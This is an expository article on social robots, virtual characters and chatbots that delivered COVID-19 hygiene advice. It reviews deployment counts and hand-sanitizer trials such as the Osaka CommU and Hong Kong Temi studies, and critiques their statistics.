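# Social robots and virtual characters as messengers of COVID-19 health advice

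## Social robots, virtual characters and COVID-19 advice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, shops, universities, care homes and health agencies used robots and animated on-screen characters to pass on health advice. Some reminded passers-by to clean their hands or wear a mask. Others explained the precautions, or answered questions about the disease and later about vaccines. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) includes a photograph of an early case, a humanoid robot called Pepper that a German supermarket placed at its checkout in April 2020 to remind shoppers of the new hygiene rules. Researchers have since tested whether people act differently after hearing advice from a robot or virtual character, and the answer depends a good deal on what they measure.

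### What health authorities asked of the public

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. There was no vaccine yet, so slowing the virus depended largely on how people behaved near one another. Health authorities then believed that it spread mainly in droplets between people within about a metre, and sometimes via surfaces. In *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (5 June 2020), WHO asked everyone to stay at least 1 metre from others, avoid crowds, clean their hands often, cough into a bent elbow or a tissue, and avoid touching their eyes, nose and mouth. It also advised governments to encourage masks in places such as shops and public transport wherever the virus was circulating. Most of the robots and virtual characters promoted masks, hand cleaning and distancing.

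These are small acts that people must repeat many times a day, usually while thinking about something else, so a reminder is most useful at the door or in the queue. Staff can give reminders, but there were too few of them. Rambaud, van Woerden and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Chatbot in a Pandemic*, describe automated advice as a tool for emergencies in which "human resources are stretched thin". Greeting visitors was also risky, since an employee who greets every one may spend a whole shift closer to people than WHO advised. Many countries cut back face-to-face health services for the same reason, as Loveys, Lloyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Development of a Virtual Human for Supporting Tobacco Cessation*, which left people with fewer places to get advice.

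Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of the CDC's advice on face masks* (2021) records how often the American advice changed. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general told the public to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" On 3 April federal officials recommended masks in public for everyone over two. In May 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told fully vaccinated people that they could go without masks in most places, and on 27 July it asked them to wear masks again indoors wherever the virus was surging. Employers had to brief their staff again after each change. Having a machine give the advice does not remove that work, because somebody still has to rewrite what it says. The chatbot that Rambaud's team ran for WHO's European office and UNICEF grew from about 20 questions and answers to more than 200 in a year and a half, with translations to check at each update.

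### Robots, characters and chatbots

Researchers have no agreed definition of a social robot. Many use Bartneck and Forlizzi's, which appears in *The Use of Robots in the Workplace* and describes an "autonomous or semi-autonomous robot" that communicates by following the behavioural norms people expect of it. Lempe, Guinemer and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*, require a physical body, which excludes chatbots and on-screen figures. A useful core definition is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. This includes Pepper but not a machine that disinfects a floor without addressing anyone. Autonomy is a less useful criterion because people often operate these robots remotely.

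An embodied conversational agent, or virtual character, is an animated figure on a screen that converses using voice, face and gesture. Kramer, ter Stal and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Embodied Conversational Agents for Coaching People in a Healthy Lifestyle*, describe such agents as simulating face-to-face counselling. The company Soul Machines built WHO's virtual character, Florence, which went online in September 2020. Florence looks like a young woman, and users speak or type to the character through a web page. Its main subject is quitting tobacco, but it also covers COVID-19 vaccines and common myths about the disease.

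A text chatbot converses in writing and has no face or body. One example is HealthBuddy+, the WHO and UNICEF system that Rambaud's team ran. Users could pick a question from a menu or type their own, on national websites and in messaging apps such as Viber and Telegram. Simpler chatbots offer only a menu. According to the World Economic Forum's *WHO launches COVID-19 health alert service with Facebook and WhatsApp* (2020), in March 2020 anyone could send "hi" to a WhatsApp number and receive a list of topics from WHO.

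Agents in all of these forms can be either scripted or generative. A scripted agent chooses among sentences that people wrote in advance, while a generative agent composes its own with a language model. Florence is scripted. Its software follows a fixed map of possible conversations, a design its developers chose to keep the health information accurate. The label "AI chatbot" can obscure this difference. HealthBuddy+, for example, used language processing to interpret a user's question but then retrieved a stored answer. Generative agents became common only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when most of the pandemic experiments were already over.

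### From message to behaviour

*Using Multiple Robots to Increase Suggestion Persuasiveness in Public Space* (Tae, Ogawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a hand-sanitizer experiment at Osaka University. In July and August 2020, the researchers put a dispenser at each end of an entrance corridor. On some days they added one or three CommU robots, small humanoids with moving eyes, mouths and arms. The robots spoke short phrases about clean hands as people walked past, and more people used the sanitizer on those days than on days without a robot.

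One possible reason is that a talking figure in a corridor makes people look up and see the bottle, and what it says may hardly matter.

Reminders work on people who already intend to clean their hands but forget. "Don't forget the sanitizer!", one of the CommU phrases, gives no reason to use sanitizer and no new information. *Promoting hand hygiene in a chemotherapy day center* offers a similar explanation for Temi, a robot that prompted patients at a clinic to clean their hands. Reminders can lose their effect, though. Tae and colleagues cite older persuasion research in which too much repetition turned people against a message.

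Other people do not know what to do or how to do it properly, so a machine has to explain. In *A Robot-Mediated Activity Using the Nao Robot to Promote COVID-19 Precautionary Measures*, the small humanoid Nao used its hands to show older adults how to wear a mask and clean their hands. Persuasion is another separate task, for people who understand the advice but are not inclined to follow it.

The last possibility is that people behave better because they feel watched. A robot has eyes and may have a camera, so a person who would walk past a poster may hesitate to ignore a robot that seems to be looking at them. Tae and colleagues aimed their cameras at feet and hands because filming faces might have changed what people did. They could not remove this risk entirely, since notices on the walls announced an experiment and the experimenter stood nearby.

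The best-known theory of persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. It describes a central route, in which a person weighs the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which the person responds to surface cues, such as how likeable or expert the speaker seems, or how many speakers there are. Which route dominates depends on whether the person is motivated and able to think about the subject at that moment.

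Two people who hear a CommU robot say "Clean hands protect your health" might use the dispenser for different reasons. One is about to visit an elderly relative, thinks about the handrail she has just held, and decides that the claim is right. The other is late for a class, notices only a charming little robot, and uses the dispenser because it seems a nice thing to do. An observer would record the same behaviour for both, but the model predicts that the first person's change of mind will last longer and guide her behaviour elsewhere, including at doors with no robot. The model also allows for a third person who already believed in clean hands and only needed the prompt. Tae and colleagues did not interview the people in their corridor, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone was persuaded.

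### What studies measure

Studies of social robots and virtual characters measure different outcomes, which can be roughly ordered by how close they are to the goal of the advice, fewer infections. The furthest from that goal is whether people liked the robot or character. Next come whether they understood the advice, intended to follow it, later reported following it, and were observed following it. The last is whether infections fell.

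Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Someone can enjoy a robot and learn nothing from it, or understand the advice and reject it. People who intend to follow the advice may not do so when they are in a hurry or the hand sanitizer dispenser is empty. Self-reports are less reliable because people misremember what they did and want to look responsible. Observation avoids those problems, but it usually covers a few seconds in one place, and a person who cleans their hands beside a robot may not do so at home.

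The evaluation of Florence measured only users' experience and intentions. Loveys and colleagues surveyed 115 users, who rated their overall experience 3.17 out of 4 on average. Of the 112 who answered a question about stop-smoking services, 50 planned to try the ones Florence recommended and 49 said "maybe". These results are encouraging for a designer, but the survey was optional and appeared at the end of the conversation, so it probably missed many of the people who gave up early. The researchers also didn't check who went on to use a service or quit smoking. The developers call for trials to test whether Florence works.

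Lempe and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean people's willingness or intention to use a technology, which is different from willingness to follow the health advice it gives. A person can be very willing to chat with a robot but have no intention of wearing a mask.

Even an observed change in behaviour does not show that infections fell. WHO's 2020 guidance cites trials in American university residences in which masks may have reduced influenza-like illness but had no effect on laboratory-confirmed influenza. These trials do not prove that masks are useless, because they concerned a different virus and the same guidance cites observational studies that linked masks with protection against coronaviruses. But they show that researchers can change a behaviour without finding the expected drop in infections. WHO also warned that masks might give wearers a false sense of security and make them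 careless about distance and hand cleaning. This could offset some of the benefit of a robot that increased mask wearing, and a study that measured only mask wearing would miss this effect.

Reviews that combine many studies have the same problem. *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Ma and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 outcomes from randomised trials of realistic virtual characters and found an average advantage of 0.17 standard deviations over control conditions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29). This small effect combines attitudes towards health with health itself, so it cannot show how many more people would wear masks or wash their hands. Little had changed by 2026. *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Health Care Populations* (Shu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of robots and virtual agents in health care, including 22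 randomised trials. The trials generally reported benefits, but their outcome measures varied widely, and the reviewers did not formally grade the quality of the studies.

When researchers do observe behaviour, the clearest summary is the percentage-point difference: the share of people complying in one condition minus the share complying in another. The Osaka figures for people entering the building with no robot and with one robot give an example:

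When no robot was present, 74 of the 509 people entering (14.5%) used the sanitizer. With one robot present, 138 of 382 (36.1%) used it, a difference of 21.6 percentage points.

The same result is also a relative increase of almost 150%, which sounds far more dramatic. Relative figures are hard to interpret without the starting level. For example, the Temi study reported an 83% increase in hand hygiene among patients, which could be a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 92%.

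### Hidden operators and the novelty effect

Many robots that seem to act by themselves have a person at the controls. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up, after the story in which a man behind a curtain operates the wizard. Henschel and colleagues mention a much earlier example, the "Turk", an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside. Researchers now usually use the set-up to study how people respond to a machine before anyone has built software that can run it. *Embodied Conversational Agents for Patients With Dementia* lists a partly automated version that researchers used to test a cartoon-like character on a computer screen.

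In the Osaka experiment, the operator stood in plain view with a smartphone and pressed a button as each person came past. Software then picked one of twelve phrases at random, skipping the last three it had used. Nobody told the passers-by who was controlling the robots, and the researchers did not check how many guessed. Tae and colleagues chose remote control because they judged unrestricted conversation too broad for an autonomous robot.

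A set-up like this can show how people respond to a well-timed robot, but not whether software would time the phrases equally well. It also cannot show that the robot saves labour, because one person was running it the whole time. This gap is serious because the technology appealed mainly as a response to staff shortages.

The novelty effect is a response people have to a machine because it is unfamiliar. Long-term studies have often found that people engage less with a robot over time. Henschel and colleagues call the novelty effect a common problem in social robotics and cite interviews with experienced users of the robot Pepper, one of whom said that people who met it quickly lost interest. In a pandemic, novelty can inflate compliance during the first days of a trial and draw a crowd around a machine meant to keep people apart.

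Tae and colleagues ran their experiment for two hours a day on nine days, and robots were present on only six. They alternated the conditions, which helps to spread differences between days across the conditions, but every robot day fell within the first two weeks. To detect a decline in compliance, a trial would need to run longer in a place where the same people keep passing, and compare compliance in the first days with compliance some months later.

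## What was proposed and what was deployed

Early proposals for using robots against COVID-19 were mostly about disinfecting rooms, carrying supplies and letting doctors see patients from a distance, and included little about health advice. But when researchers counted the social robots that organisations deployed in 2020, they found that giving safety advice was one of the most common jobs.

### The proposals of 2020

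*Combating COVID-19* (Yang, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), an editorial published in *Science Robotics* on 25 March, named four areas where robots could help. American government workshops during the 2015 Ebola outbreak had identified three of them: clinical care, logistics and reconnaissance (which included checking whether people kept to voluntary quarantine). COVID-19 added a fourth, keeping workplaces and the economy going.

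In their editorial, Yang and colleagues gave social robots only a few sentences. They suggested that the robots could keep isolated patients company and help them stick to their treatment, but called this a challenging area because such a robot needs a detailed model of what a person knows, believes and feels. They didn't mention using robots to remind people to wear masks, which was much closer to what existing robots could do, since a robot at a door can say the same thing to everyone.

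In July 2020 the roboticists Brian Scassellati and Marynel Vázquez discussed social uses of robots in the same journal. Wells (2020), in *The potential of socially assistive robots during infectious disease outbreaks*, reports that they wanted robots to help people keep their distance, look after their mental health, continue their education and get back to work. Many of the examples are telepresence robots, which let a person see, talk and move around somewhere else by remote control. Someone could use one to check on a vulnerable relative or arrange a play date for a child. These robots were meant to make distancing easier to bear, rather than to tell people to keep apart. Scassellati and Vázquez argued that a physical robot could do this better than a video call, but Wells mentions no trial that compared the two.

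*Why it is time to stop ostracizing social robots* (Aymerich-Franch, 2020) proposed three roles for social robots in the pandemic. A liaison takes over a task that would normally bring people into contact, such as checking in a patient. A safeguard helps keep a place free of infection, and a well-being coach offers therapy or entertainment. The safeguard role includes advice about precautions, disinfection, patrols and mask checks.

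Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who also co-wrote the *Science Robotics* editorial, argued in *Robots have demonstrated their crucial role in pandemics* that new inventions were unlikely to arrive in time. Murphy said emergency workers are too busy to learn unfamiliar technology or keep rebooting a prototype, so it is usually better to adapt a robot that people already use. Murphy also noted that some robots were already rolling through crowds and broadcasting messages about the virus and distancing.

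In *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (September 2020), Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs and colleagues similarly warned about relying on demonstration systems. They still expected much of the growth in robot use to continue after the pandemic, and they called for more public investment in Canadian robotics. They were members of a robotics institute in Toronto, so their field stood to gain from that money.

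### Where social robots worked

Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2022), in *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being*, studied what social robots were actually doing. They identified 240 deployments of 86 robot models in 41 countries between March and November 2020. They searched the web for terms such as "COVID-19" and "social robots" and went through more than 1,000 sources, including news stories, technology blogs, research papers, and robot makers' websites and social media accounts. When they found a case, they looked for other sources to check it against.

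The researchers included only robots that organisations had deployed or adapted because of the pandemic, for use by their intended users. A robot also had to have a body, communicate, move, and work at least partly by itself. They relaxed some of these rules for remote-controlled machines that were the only case they could find in a country or that did something new. This made the list more varied, but some of the 41 countries are there only because of an exception.

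Delivery was the most common function, with 106 cases, followed by telepresence with 95, safety advice with 77 and enforcement of precautions with 67. These figures overlap because 190 of the 240 deployments combined several functions. For example, the same robot might greet a visitor, take their temperature and ask them to put on a mask.

The figure of 77 also covers more than advice about precautions. In 53 cases the robot gave general advice about safety measures or how to behave in a particular place. In the other 24 it checked a person's temperature or asked about symptoms, then gave personalized advice, telling people who seemed ill to seek medical help. This is closer to medical screening, so 53 is the better estimate of how many of these robots promoted everyday precautions.

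Enforcement robots could detect a missing mask, people standing too close together or a possible fever, and respond by asking for a mask, telling people to move apart or refusing entry. Most worked at building entrances, though some patrolled parks and streets. Enforcement and advice can sound the same, since both may end with a robot telling someone to wear a mask.

Just over half of the deployments, 122, were in hospitals, and another 22 were in nursing homes. The researchers found only six in shopping malls and four in stores, so the Pepper robot at the German supermarket checkout was in an unusual place for a social robot. Hospital visitors may already be thinking about infection, and staff are usually nearby to back up what a robot says. An experiment in a supermarket or a university corridor may therefore be a poor guide to how people responded where most of these robots worked.

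The only robot models with a single function were for delivery or disinfection, so every model that gave advice also did something else. Temi, the most common model, performed 15 functions across 30 deployments. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer note that most of the functions they found were technically available before the pandemic. A hospital that already had a talking robot at reception could probably add a sentence about masks with little work.

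### Publicity and missing cases

Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer warn that their sample is not representative. They could not count every social robot, so they collected as many cases as they could find. What they found depended on language, media coverage and how much information was online. A hospital that issued a press release about its new robot was more likely to be included than one that used the same robot without publicising it. Safety advice featured in 32% of the cases, but the share among all social robots could have been much higher or lower.

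Several manufacturers offered robots free to hospitals, nursing homes and older people living alone, both to help during the pandemic and to promote their products. According to Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer, these offers generated publicity, and press releases about the robots were generally positive. Because the researchers relied partly on news stories and manufacturers' websites, a good marketing campaign could have added cases to their count. Free robots are also weak evidence of demand, since recipients didn't have to decide whether they were worth the price.

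### Why another count found more

In *An analysis of international use of robots for COVID-19* (2021), Murphy, Gandudi and colleagues at Texas A&M report 338 instances of robot use in 48 countries during the year from 24 January 2020. Of these, 219 involved ground robots, 117 aerial robots and two marine robots. The count covers all kinds of robots, including drones that sprayed disinfectant and robots that moved goods around warehouses, most of which would not qualify as social robots.

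The two teams also counted differently. The Texas A&M researchers searched each week for English keywords and collected 424 reports, of which 400 described robots in use. Merging duplicate reports left 272 entries. The researchers then split any entry that described several robots or uses, which raised the total to 338. *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, 2020), an earlier version of the count, gives the example of LHF-Connect, a robot that counted as three instances because it connected health workers with patients, patients with their families, and people in quarantine with others. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer would normally record a robot with several jobs in one place as a single deployment.

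| | Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer | Murphy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to November 2020 | 24 January 2020 to 23 January 2021 |
| Robots included | Social robots | Ground, aerial and marine robots |
| What counts as one | A deployment, often with several functions | One robot paired with one use |
| Total | 240 | 338 |
| Countries | 41 | 48 |

Neither total shows how many machines there were. In the Texas A&M count, for example, an order for several disinfection robots could appear as one instance.

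The gap is much wider for health advice. The earlier Texas A&M count, which ran to July 2020, had 203 instances, and robots broadcast public announcements about COVID-19 and distancing in only six of them. One reason is that the list contained so many drones, delivery carts and disinfection machines. Another is probably that the researchers listed announcements as a use in public safety work, so a hospital reception robot that also mentioned masks could easily have gone under another heading. They also listed police drones separately, as quarantine enforcement, even though some carried loudspeakers for verbal warnings. Judging by both counts, advice seems to have been a common extra task for social robots but seldom the main reason for using one.

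People operated the robots remotely in 105 of those 203 instances, as the researchers did in Osaka. The full-year count also supports Murphy's advice about prototypes, since 78% of instances involved existing robots in established uses.

### Chatbots and virtual characters

Software agents could be deployed within days. *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions* (McKillop, South and colleagues, 2021) describes Watson Assistant, an IBM system that organisations use to build their own conversational agents. In March 2020, IBM began offering it for COVID-19 information, free for at least 90 days. New users took five working days on average to get started.

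Like HealthBuddy+, the software could match a question to a stored answer. Two physicians reviewed the answers to common questions. The software could also look up quickly changing figures, such as case counts, in an outside source.

By 10 August 2020, 101 organisations had used the system. McKillop and colleagues had usage data for 37 of them, in nine countries, and 24 of the 37 were government agencies. Together, the 37 organisations' agents had sent more than 6.8 million messages since 30 March.

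The researchers counted every piece of text an agent sent, so this large total doesn't show how many people the agents reached. Many of the messages may have had nothing to do with precautions, because the agents also answered questions about testing, unemployment benefits and university exams. The study gives no breakdown by topic.

Conversations were short, averaging 1.9 to 3.5 questions and answers depending on the type of organisation. McKillop and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents answered most questions efficiently. It could also mean that people gave up, and the researchers did not measure whether users got an answer or were satisfied. Like the free robots, the offer had a commercial side, because it introduced many organisations to a product that IBM sells. IBM also funded the study.

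Most software agents had no face. Lim, Custodio and colleagues (2024), in *General Characteristics and Design Taxonomy of Chatbots for COVID-19*, reviewed papers on 56 systems and found that 32 had no visual character, 19 had one, and the other five were not described in enough detail to tell. Only 16 of the 56 used voice as well as text, so some of the 19 may not have been able to hold a spoken conversation. WHO's Florence was therefore unusual. Lim and colleagues suggest that developers put function first because social features would have taken longer to build.

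The review is a better guide to what researchers were designing than to what the public was using. Developers had released only 26 of the 56 systems, and ten were still at the concept stage. The review also covered only papers in English, so it would have missed any government or company chatbot that no English-language paper described.

### What the counts leave out

A deployment count shows that an organisation deployed a robot, but not how many people listened to it or did what it asked. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer write that social robots reduced the workload of hospital staff and helped keep them safe, but acknowledge that they had no data on how well the robots performed. Reports in the Texas A&M database often left out how long a robot had worked, and the researchers think some entries were probably demonstrations. A robot demonstrated for one afternoon could therefore count as much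 as one that worked every day for a year.

Comparing infection rates in places with and without robots would not reliably show whether the robots helped. Four of the eight countries with the most instances started using robots as infections surged, so robots and infections could have increased together even if the robots were helping.

Some people questioned the robots' effectiveness at the time. Murphy, Clendenin and colleagues (2021), in *EAGER*, a summary of the Texas A&M project, list 59 reports that raised ethical concerns, nine of them about unproven claims that robots worked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How robots became essential workers in the COVID-19 response*, it was unclear how effective drones were at enforcing lockdowns and distancing.

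*Analysis of the Use of Robots for the Second Year*, by Murphy, Kathasagaram and colleagues, gives some evidence about which uses lasted. New instances of robot use fell to 80 between January 2021 and January 2022, from 338 the year before. Quarantine enforcement dropped from first to fourth place among public safety uses, probably because lockdowns were ending. The share of aerial robots fell from 34% to 15%. Robots that supported work and education were now the largest group.

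These figures count only new reports, so they cannot show whether a robot from 2020 was still running in 2022. Journalists may have lost interest, or organisations may have kept their old robots without buying more. The researchers found no new reports of telepresence robots in nursing homes and similar places, and they suggest that visitors had returned or that people were keeping in touch by laptop. If laptops were the reason, people had replaced these robots with ordinary video calls, which Scassellati and Vázquez had hoped the robots would improve on.

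Robots that gave health advice are particularly hard to track in this way because most were also used for other tasks. A hospital could remove the message about masks and keep using the robot at reception.

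## Robots that remind people to clean their hands

Reminding people to clean their hands was one of the simplest jobs for social robots during the pandemic, because the message fits in a sentence, the dispenser is within reach, and an observer can count the people who use it. Teams in Japan, Hong Kong, Ireland and Scotland all reported more or better hand cleaning with a robot present. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the robot caused, or whether something cheaper would have worked as well.

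### The Osaka corridor

The hand-sanitizer experiment at Osaka University is the most informative of these studies because the researchers repeatedly added and removed the robots. Tae and colleagues watched the entrance corridor from 11:00 to 13:00 on nine days between 21 July and 7 August 2020. They tested no robot, one CommU and three CommUs for three days each. They counted 2,258 passages. The number of people was smaller because anyone who entered and left could be counted twice, and regulars could be counted on several days.

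Passers-by heard three phrases whether there was one robot or three, so the researchers could change the number of speakers without changing the number of messages. With three robots, each spoke once as the person drew level with it. With one, the operator made it speak at the same three moments. The researchers expected extra speakers to help because earlier research suggested that several sources can be more persuasive than one, as long as listeners are not distracted and see the sources as separate individuals rather than a single group.

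| Share using the sanitizer | No robot | One robot | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going in | 15% (74 of 509) | 36% (138 of 382) | 41% (of 264) |
| Going out | 5% (20 of 402) | 20% (76 of 376) | 28% (91 of 325) |

One robot was associated with a rise in sanitizer use of about 22 percentage points among people entering and 15 points among people leaving. If the robot caused the whole difference, it produced about 140 extra uses in six hours, or 23 an hour. Tae and colleagues suggest that people leaving used less sanitizer in every condition because they were less afraid of infection when leaving an enclosed space. Some had probably also cleaned their hands on the way in.

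The table leaves out one count because the published figure is wrong. Tae and colleagues give the count behind the 41% as 10 of 264, which is only 4%. In a group of 264, 41% would be about 108 people, and the paper's test statistics fit 109 exactly, so a digit probably went missing.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether three robots worked better than one for people going out. Tae and colleagues report no significant difference in the results section (Z = 2.41, p = 0.016) but describe a significant further increase in the discussion. They used the Holm correction, which reduces the risk of false positives when researchers make several comparisons. It sets stricter thresholds for the smaller p-values and compares the largest with the usual 0.05. The largest here is 0.016, so the difference was significant by their own test.

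Another possible source of error is that the operator also recorded the results. The smartphone page that triggered the robots had buttons for noting each person's route and whether they used the sanitizer, so the operator always knew how many robots were present while counting. Cameras above the dispensers provided a check on the counts, as did the bottles, which the researchers weighed each day. The bottles lost between 0.8 and 0.9 grams per recorded use in all three conditions, as one would expect if the counts were about right. Tae and colleagues are cautious about the weights because people outside the experiment used the bottles too.

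Some people may also have avoided the robots. Notices told passers-by that they could take a separate route if they did not want to take part, and the researchers did not count people who took it. They recorded 911 passages on the days without robots, 758 with one robot and 589 with three. If people who disliked robots or sanitizer took the other route, those left in the corridor would have been unusually willing to comply. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the number of people using the sanitizer rose as well as the share. With one robot, 138 people going in used it, compared with 74 with no robot, even though fewer people came through.

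### Why three days per condition is so few

The paper's significance tests treat each passage through the corridor as independent. But people who use a corridor on the same day have seen the same news and had the same weather, and some of them arrive together, so they tend to behave alike. The researchers changed the number of robots from day to day and ran each condition on only three days, so one unusual day could shift the result for a condition.

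Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people observed per day and ρ measures how much more alike people on the same day are than people on different days. ρ is 0 if the day makes no difference and 1 if everyone on a given day does the same thing. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide an equally precise estimate.

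Tae and colleagues do not report ρ, so the value of 0.05 used here is only an illustration. It would mean that the share of people using the sanitizer typically varied by roughly 10 percentage points from one day to another under the same condition. For people going in, the calculation is:

- With no robot, about 170 people came in per day. The design effect is 1 + 169 × 0.05, or about 9.5, so the 509 observations are worth about 54.
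- With one robot, about 127 people came in per day. The design effect is 1 + 126 × 0.05, or 7.3, so the 382 observations are worth about 52.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance could easily move it, grows from 2.9 percentage points to 8.3. Z is the difference divided by its standard error, so it falls from 7.5 to 2.6. Other values of ρ give very different answers:

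| Assumed ρ | Z, no robot against one robot, going in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.9 |

A Z above 1.96 normally counts as significant, but that threshold assumes a good estimate of day-to-day variation, which six days cannot provide. A standard adjustment for comparing three days with three others raises the threshold to about 2.8, so with a ρ of 0.05 the result would fall just below it.

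The problem remains even without an assumed ρ. Suppose that sanitizer use was higher on all three one-robot days than on any of the three days without a robot. There are 20 ways to divide six days into two labelled groups of three, so this result would occur one time in 20 even if the robot had no effect. Combining the one-robot and three-robot days could give stronger evidence, because if the robots had no effect, the three days without them would be the three lowest of the nine only one time in 84. But Tae and colleagues published totals for each condition, not each day, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

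A robot probably increased sanitizer use in the corridor. The difference was large in both directions of travel, although both sets of figures come from the same nine days, so they are not two separate experiments. News about the virus is an unlikely explanation, because Japan reported an average of about 1,070 new infections on the days without robots, 1,180 on the one-robot days and 1,010 on the three-robot days. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the evidence that three robots work better than one is weaker still. For people going out, the same assumption about ρ cuts the Z for that comparison from 2.4 to 0.9.

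### Temi in a chemotherapy clinic

*Promoting hand hygiene in a chemotherapy day center* describes a longer trial, run at Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong in 2023, after the peak of the pandemic. Chemotherapy often weakens the immune system, so hand cleaning matters in such a clinic whether or not COVID-19 is spreading. The researchers put pressure sensors under 53 bottles of hand rub and counted pumps for two months without a robot, then for two months with Temi. The robot stood at the entrance each morning and later drove between seven spots, playing five-minute videos about hand hygiene.

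Use of the seven bottles meant for patients rose from 35 to 64 pumps per 100 patient attendances, which is the reported 83% increase. One person could pump twice or use several bottles during a visit, so these rates are not the percentage of patients who cleaned their hands.

A nurse also watched the reception area for 20 minutes each morning. In the two months before Temi arrived, 3 of the 656 patients the nurse observed used the hand rub there (0.5%). With Temi at the entrance, 33 of 654 did (5.0%). Use rose tenfold, but 95% of patients still didn't use the hand rub at reception, and the researchers call the uptake "alarmingly low".

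Staff hand cleaning did not change significantly on either measure. Use of the 13 staff bottles went from 226 to 201 pumps per 100 patient attendances, and the nurse found that staff compliance averaged 74% over the whole study. Temi's videos were mainly for patients, and staff already had training and established routines. Use of the 33 bottles that patients and staff shared rose from 207 to 267 pumps. The researchers reasonably attribute this rise to patients, because use of the staff bottles did not increase, but the sensors could not identify who used each bottle.

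The trial's main weakness is that all the months with the robot came after all the months without it, so anything else that changed in August 2023 could have contributed to the rise. The staff bottles provide a partial check, since a general push for cleaner hands would probably have affected their use too. But a change that affected only patients, such as a receptionist starting to point out the bottles, would look the same as an effect of the robot.

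The researchers also compared the hours when Temi was working with the other hours of the same days. The patient bottles recorded 30 pumps per 100 attendances in the robot hours and 25 in the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that the habit lasted, at least for a short time. This is possible because most patients in those months had been to the clinic before and could have remembered the robot. But the same pattern would appear if something other than the robot had caused the rise. Removing Temi for a few weeks and then bringing it back would have helped to separate the two explanations.

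The trial compared the educational materials about hand hygiene already on display in the clinic with those same materials plus a robot. It didn't test a new sign, or an ordinary screen playing the same videos, so it doesn't establish the researchers' further claim that the robot was more effective than signs and other passive reminders.

### An unclear 29%

DAVE, a humanoid robot about four feet tall from SoftBank Robotics, asked people at an Irish hospital whether they would like to clean their hands. It then played a video of the handwashing technique that WHO recommends. Worlikar, O’Connell and O’Keeffe (2021) report in *Bot the difference* that hand hygiene improved by 29% compared with an earlier count without the robot.

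Worlikar and colleagues describe the starting level as low but do not give it, and they don't say whether DAVE's 29% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The Hong Kong researchers cite that figure alongside their own 83%, but the two are not comparable. The studies also observed different groups of people. Worlikar and colleagues counted at entrances that patients, visitors and staff all used, so their result could depend on how many of the people passing were staff.

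### Washing hands properly

WallBo, a small robot shaped like a hand, talked children at the sink through the ten steps of handwashing and showed each step on a screen. *Assessing Children's First Impressions of "WallBo"* (Deshmukh, Riddoch and Cross, 2021) describes a week-long trial in March 2021 with 16 pupils aged six and seven at a Glasgow primary school. A researcher in the classroom controlled the robot.

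Before the children met WallBo, they completed an average of 53% of the ten handwashing steps. During one-to-one sessions with the robot, they completed 86%. These figures measure how thoroughly the children washed, not how often. Some of the improvement may have come from having more time. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that the earlier washes were rushed because the whole class was queuing for one sink, whereas each child had about a minute alone with the robot.

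The children were also following instructions as they heard them. The researchers did not film them washing without WallBo afterwards, so the trial cannot show whether they kept up the technique. There is some evidence that the children learned when to wash their hands. Before the trial, eight of the 16 said they did not know, and afterwards only two said so. But the number who said they disliked washing their hands rose from one to three. Deshmukh and colleagues wonder whether the children had become more comfortable telling the researchers the truth.

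All 16 children said they washed better with WallBo around. Some said this was because the robot was watching them, and others because it told or showed them what to do. A video might give the same instructions, but it probably wouldn't make a child feel watched in the same way. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that children may say what they think an adult researcher wants to hear.

### Would a sign do as well?

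A sign costs far less than a robot, but its message may not matter much. *Different Behavior-Change Messaging Techniques Do Not Increase Customers’ Hand Sanitization Adherence* (Booker, Cordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with a dispenser inside the entrance of a hardware store in Bendigo, Australia, and a 12-inch screen above it. In some weeks the screen showed only the words "hand sanitizer". In other weeks it showed one of 14 messages, chosen at random each hour. Some were instructions, some described what other shoppers did, and others explained that clean hands prevent the spread of COVID-19.

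Between August and November 2020, sensors counted 63,657 customers, and about 22% used the sanitizer. Average use was 21.2% with the plain label and about 22.5% across the 14 messages, and none of the differences was significant. The message "Most shoppers sanitize their hands" had the highest rate, 25.1%, but it was on screen for only 32 hours, and use varied a lot from hour to hour. The store was busy enough, and the study long enough, that a rise as large as the one in Osaka would have been easy to detect.

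This is good evidence that rewording a small sign does little, but weaker evidence about signs in general, because a labelled dispenser and a screen were present throughout. Booker and colleagues suggest that the screen may have been too small for people to notice or read. Public campaigns had also been telling everyone for months to clean their hands, so the messages may have added nothing new.

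Mobekk and Stokke (2020) compared a hospital dispenser with and without an eye-catching sign, and the sign greatly increased use among visitors. One version of the sign said only that people there use hand disinfectant, and another added that this protects your relatives. The added reason made no significant difference. Together with the hardware store results, this suggests that getting people to notice the dispenser matters more than giving them a reason to use it, at least when they already know why they should.

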